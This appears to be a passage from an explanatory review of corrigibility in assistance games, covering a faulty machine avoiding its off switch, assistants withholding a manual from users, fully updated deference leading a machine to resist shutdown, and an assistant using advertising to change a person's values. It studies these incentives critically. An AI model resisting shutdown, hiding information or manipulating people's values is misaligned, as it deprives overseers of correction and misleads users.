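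Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, gives an example in which the fault is a programming error. A machine chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 or −50, depending on θ, with both values of θ equally likely. In one machine out of ten, a wrong sign makes the machine value the −50 outcome at +54. That machine prefers the risky action whatever θ is, so nothing it could learn about θ from a shutdown order would change its choice. The loss of 50 happens in 5 per cent of games and lowers the average payoff by 2.5, which is more than the person can gain in the other games. If the designer instead hard-codes the machine to obey the button, the person can get an average of 0.9. A faulty machine will still avoid the button if it finds a way to.

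Carey argues more broadly that people most need an off switch when part of the machine's model is wrong, but the theorems about deference assume that the whole model is correct. Carey therefore recommends a small, separately verified shutdown module that works even if the rest of the system is faulty. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) records a debate over whether disobedience in these games is desirable, as Milli and colleagues suggest, or a flaw, as Carey suggests. Disobedience is desirable when the machine's model is accurate, but neither the machine nor its owner can be sure of the model's accuracy.

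A robot's model of people can prevent a person from correcting it even when the robot isn't very confident about what that person wants. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac calculate that when the block-building robot assumes people ignore it, a person who wants the wide shape can't get it if the robot initially gives that shape a probability below one third. They call such a robot incorrigible in the short term.

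### What the assistant lets the person see

People can correct only what they know about. Emmons and colleagues ask whether an assistant that fully shares a person's goals would ever have a reason to restrict what the person sees. They call an action *observation-interfering* if it leaves the person with less information than another action that has the same effects on the world.

Assuming that people are Boltzmann-rational can create such a reason. In one example, a person has to choose between two settings for a computer command. The worse setting is worth 0, and the better one is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. The assistant can show the full manual, which says which setting is better and by how much, or a summary that says only which is better. With the summary, the better setting is worth 4 on average, so the person chooses between 4 and 0. For β = 1, the formula gives these results:

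| What the person sees | Chance of error if the gap is 1 | Chance of error if the gap is 7 | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full manual | 27% | 0.1% | 3.86 |
| Summary | 1.8% | 1.8% | 3.93 |

The assistant therefore withholds the manual. Emmons and colleagues suggest that a long manual is easier to misread, but its length plays no part in the calculation. The summary helps only because it hides that some choices hardly matter, and the formula predicts that people are careless when they know this. Emmons and colleagues leave it to future work to test whether real people would choose better without this information.

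The incentive depends on β. In this example, the manual is better if β is below about 0.77, because the summary then causes too many errors when the gap is 7. With a perfectly rational person, both options earn 4. But Emmons and colleagues prove that for every positive β there is some game in which the best assistant interferes, even if neither player has private information.

The paper also describes two incentives to hide or misrepresent information that don't require the person to make random errors. An assistant that knows which versions of a program will work, but has no way to say so, may hide the others from the person. And if a person just picks the option they like best from those shown, an assistant may misrepresent the options to find out what they prefer. Both incentives disappear if the person and the assistant can communicate freely and understand each other.

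In a simulated shopping game, the person and the assistant each knew something about five products that the other didn't. When the person chose almost at random (β = 0.01), the assistant did best by hiding as many products as it could, in effect choosing for the person. As β rose and the person's choices became less random, hiding products became a worse strategy because it wasted what the person knew. An assistant that assumed too low a β would therefore have a reason to take decisions away from people who could have made them well.

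### Fully updated deference

An assistant that defers at first may stop deferring once it has learned enough about human values. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky has raised this objection to assistance games, and *Problem of fully updated deference* sets it out in detail.

Suppose a machine considers three goals equally likely to be the right one, and work towards one is worthless under the other two. If it picks a goal now, its expected reward is 1/3. If people switch it off and pursue the right goal themselves, they might achieve 0.8, so the machine would rather accept shutdown than guess. But it could also keep running, study people until it knows which goal is right, and then pursue that goal for a reward close to 1. A machine that foresees this has a reason to resist shutdown from the start.

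If the machine ends up with the right values, its refusal may do no harm. The objection matters because the machine's conclusions depend on its prior and its human model, and these may be wrong. The tempted salad-lover in the canteen, for example, takes cake on 80 per cent of days, which is 292 times a year, and salad on the other 73. A machine that assumes β = 2 treats each salad as cancelling the evidence from one cake, which leaves 219 cakes as evidence that the person values cake. If it treats "please order salad" as one more choice of the same kind, the person will have to say it 219 times to bring the machine back to even odds.

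Stuart Russell, an originator of assistance games, answered the objection in an exchange with Yudkowsky printed in *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022). Russell argues that an uncertain machine will act cautiously, ask permission and continue to observe. He says it could become certain of terrible values only if its prior gave the true ones zero probability. He adds that a machine with almost the right values would still serve people better than they could manage alone. Yudkowsky replies that the machine stops learning when further evidence is no longer worth gathering, which can happen well before it is certain. Acting on its average estimate at that point could still be disastrous.

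The writer who published the exchange concludes that the two disagree about whether the machine's model of human values could be wrong in a way that no one can correct. The canteen example shows that it could be, even if the prior includes the truth. The machine started with even odds on cake and salad, but its model of human behaviour led it to the wrong one. Russell's condition about the prior is therefore necessary but not sufficient, since the machine must also interpret behaviour correctly. The theorems on misspecification do not guarantee in general that an almost correct model of human behaviour will produce almost correct values.

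### Uncertainty about the human model

One response is to make the machine uncertain about the human model as well as about θ. In the comments on *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, one of its authors favours this over trying to perfect a single model, because eliminating every error seems impossible.

The reply works when the candidate models predict different behaviour. Suppose the machine starts by giving the β = 2 model a probability of 0.9 and the temptation model 0.1. The year's record of lunches is about 16,000 times as probable for a tempted salad-lover as for a cake-lover with β = 2. The machine therefore correctly infers that the person values salad, although it initially favoured the wrong model.

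If temptation is slightly stronger, so that tempted salad-lovers take cake on 88 per cent of days, no record of choices can distinguish them from cake-lovers with β = 2. The machine's final belief about the person's values then matches the designer's prior over human models. With the same prior as before, the probability of "values cake" settles at 0.9 as the record grows. If the designer had split the models 60 to 40, it would settle at 0.6.

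A machine that is permanently uncertain about a person's values may still have no reason to keep asking about them. If temptation affects people's answers in the same way as their choice of lunch, an objection to cake has probability 0.12 under both hypotheses, so it is evidence for neither. Even at 0.6, the machine does best to order cake without asking. As *Problem of fully updated deference* points out, a machine that can't reduce its uncertainty any further behaves just as if it had a fixed goal.

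The designer could instead assume that people are free of temptation if the machine asks them the evening before. A salad-lover would then object with probability 0.88 and a cake-lover with probability 0.12, so an objection lowers the probability of "values cake" from 0.6 to 0.17. This gives the machine a reason to ask and to listen, but the reason depends on a normative assumption about evening answers that the lunches can't confirm. If the designer makes the machine uncertain about this assumption too, the machine needs a prior over ways of interpreting an evening answer.

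Uncertainty over human models is still useful because it protects against errors that show up in behaviour, but it doesn't give people control over the prior or the rule for interpreting evidence. Another commenter on *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* notes that an assistance game lets users correct the machine's beliefs about its objective, but that we would also want them to be able to correct how it forms those beliefs. A machine that expects its current method to lead it to the right values has the same reason to resist changes to that method as a machine with a fixed goal has to resist changes to its goal.

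### Changing the person who does the correcting

A machine can also influence the values it is learning. In *Biased reward-learning in CIRL*, Armstrong considers a machine that can manipulate a person at the start of the game, for example with drugs or effective propaganda, so that the person pursues a different reward afterwards.

Suppose the canteen often runs out of salad, so an assistant can earn 0.5 per lunch by serving a salad-lover and 0.9 by serving a cake-lover. It can also show the person an advertisement that will make them choose cake from then on. On one account, the person still values salad and the advertisement has distorted their judgement. On another, they have always had a compound value, for cake if they see the advertisement and for salad if they don't. Both accounts predict the same behaviour, so the assistant needs a normative assumption to choose between them. If it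 adopts the second, it will show the advertisement and earn 0.9. The second account treats this as discovering what the person wants, although in practice the assistant has chosen their values for them.

The choice also depends on the units of each reward. If getting salad when they want salad counts for twice as much as getting cake when they want cake, leaving the person alone is worth 1.0 and the machine won't advertise. The person's behaviour is compatible with either scale, so the prior determines which one the machine uses. Armstrong considers choosing the scales so that the machine gains nothing by manipulation, but the machine would first have to identify which values are compound. It can't do this from their form alone, because an ordinary taste for salad can be described as a combination of compound values.

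The off switch gives little protection here. Once the advertisement has worked, the person wants cake and has no reason to press it.
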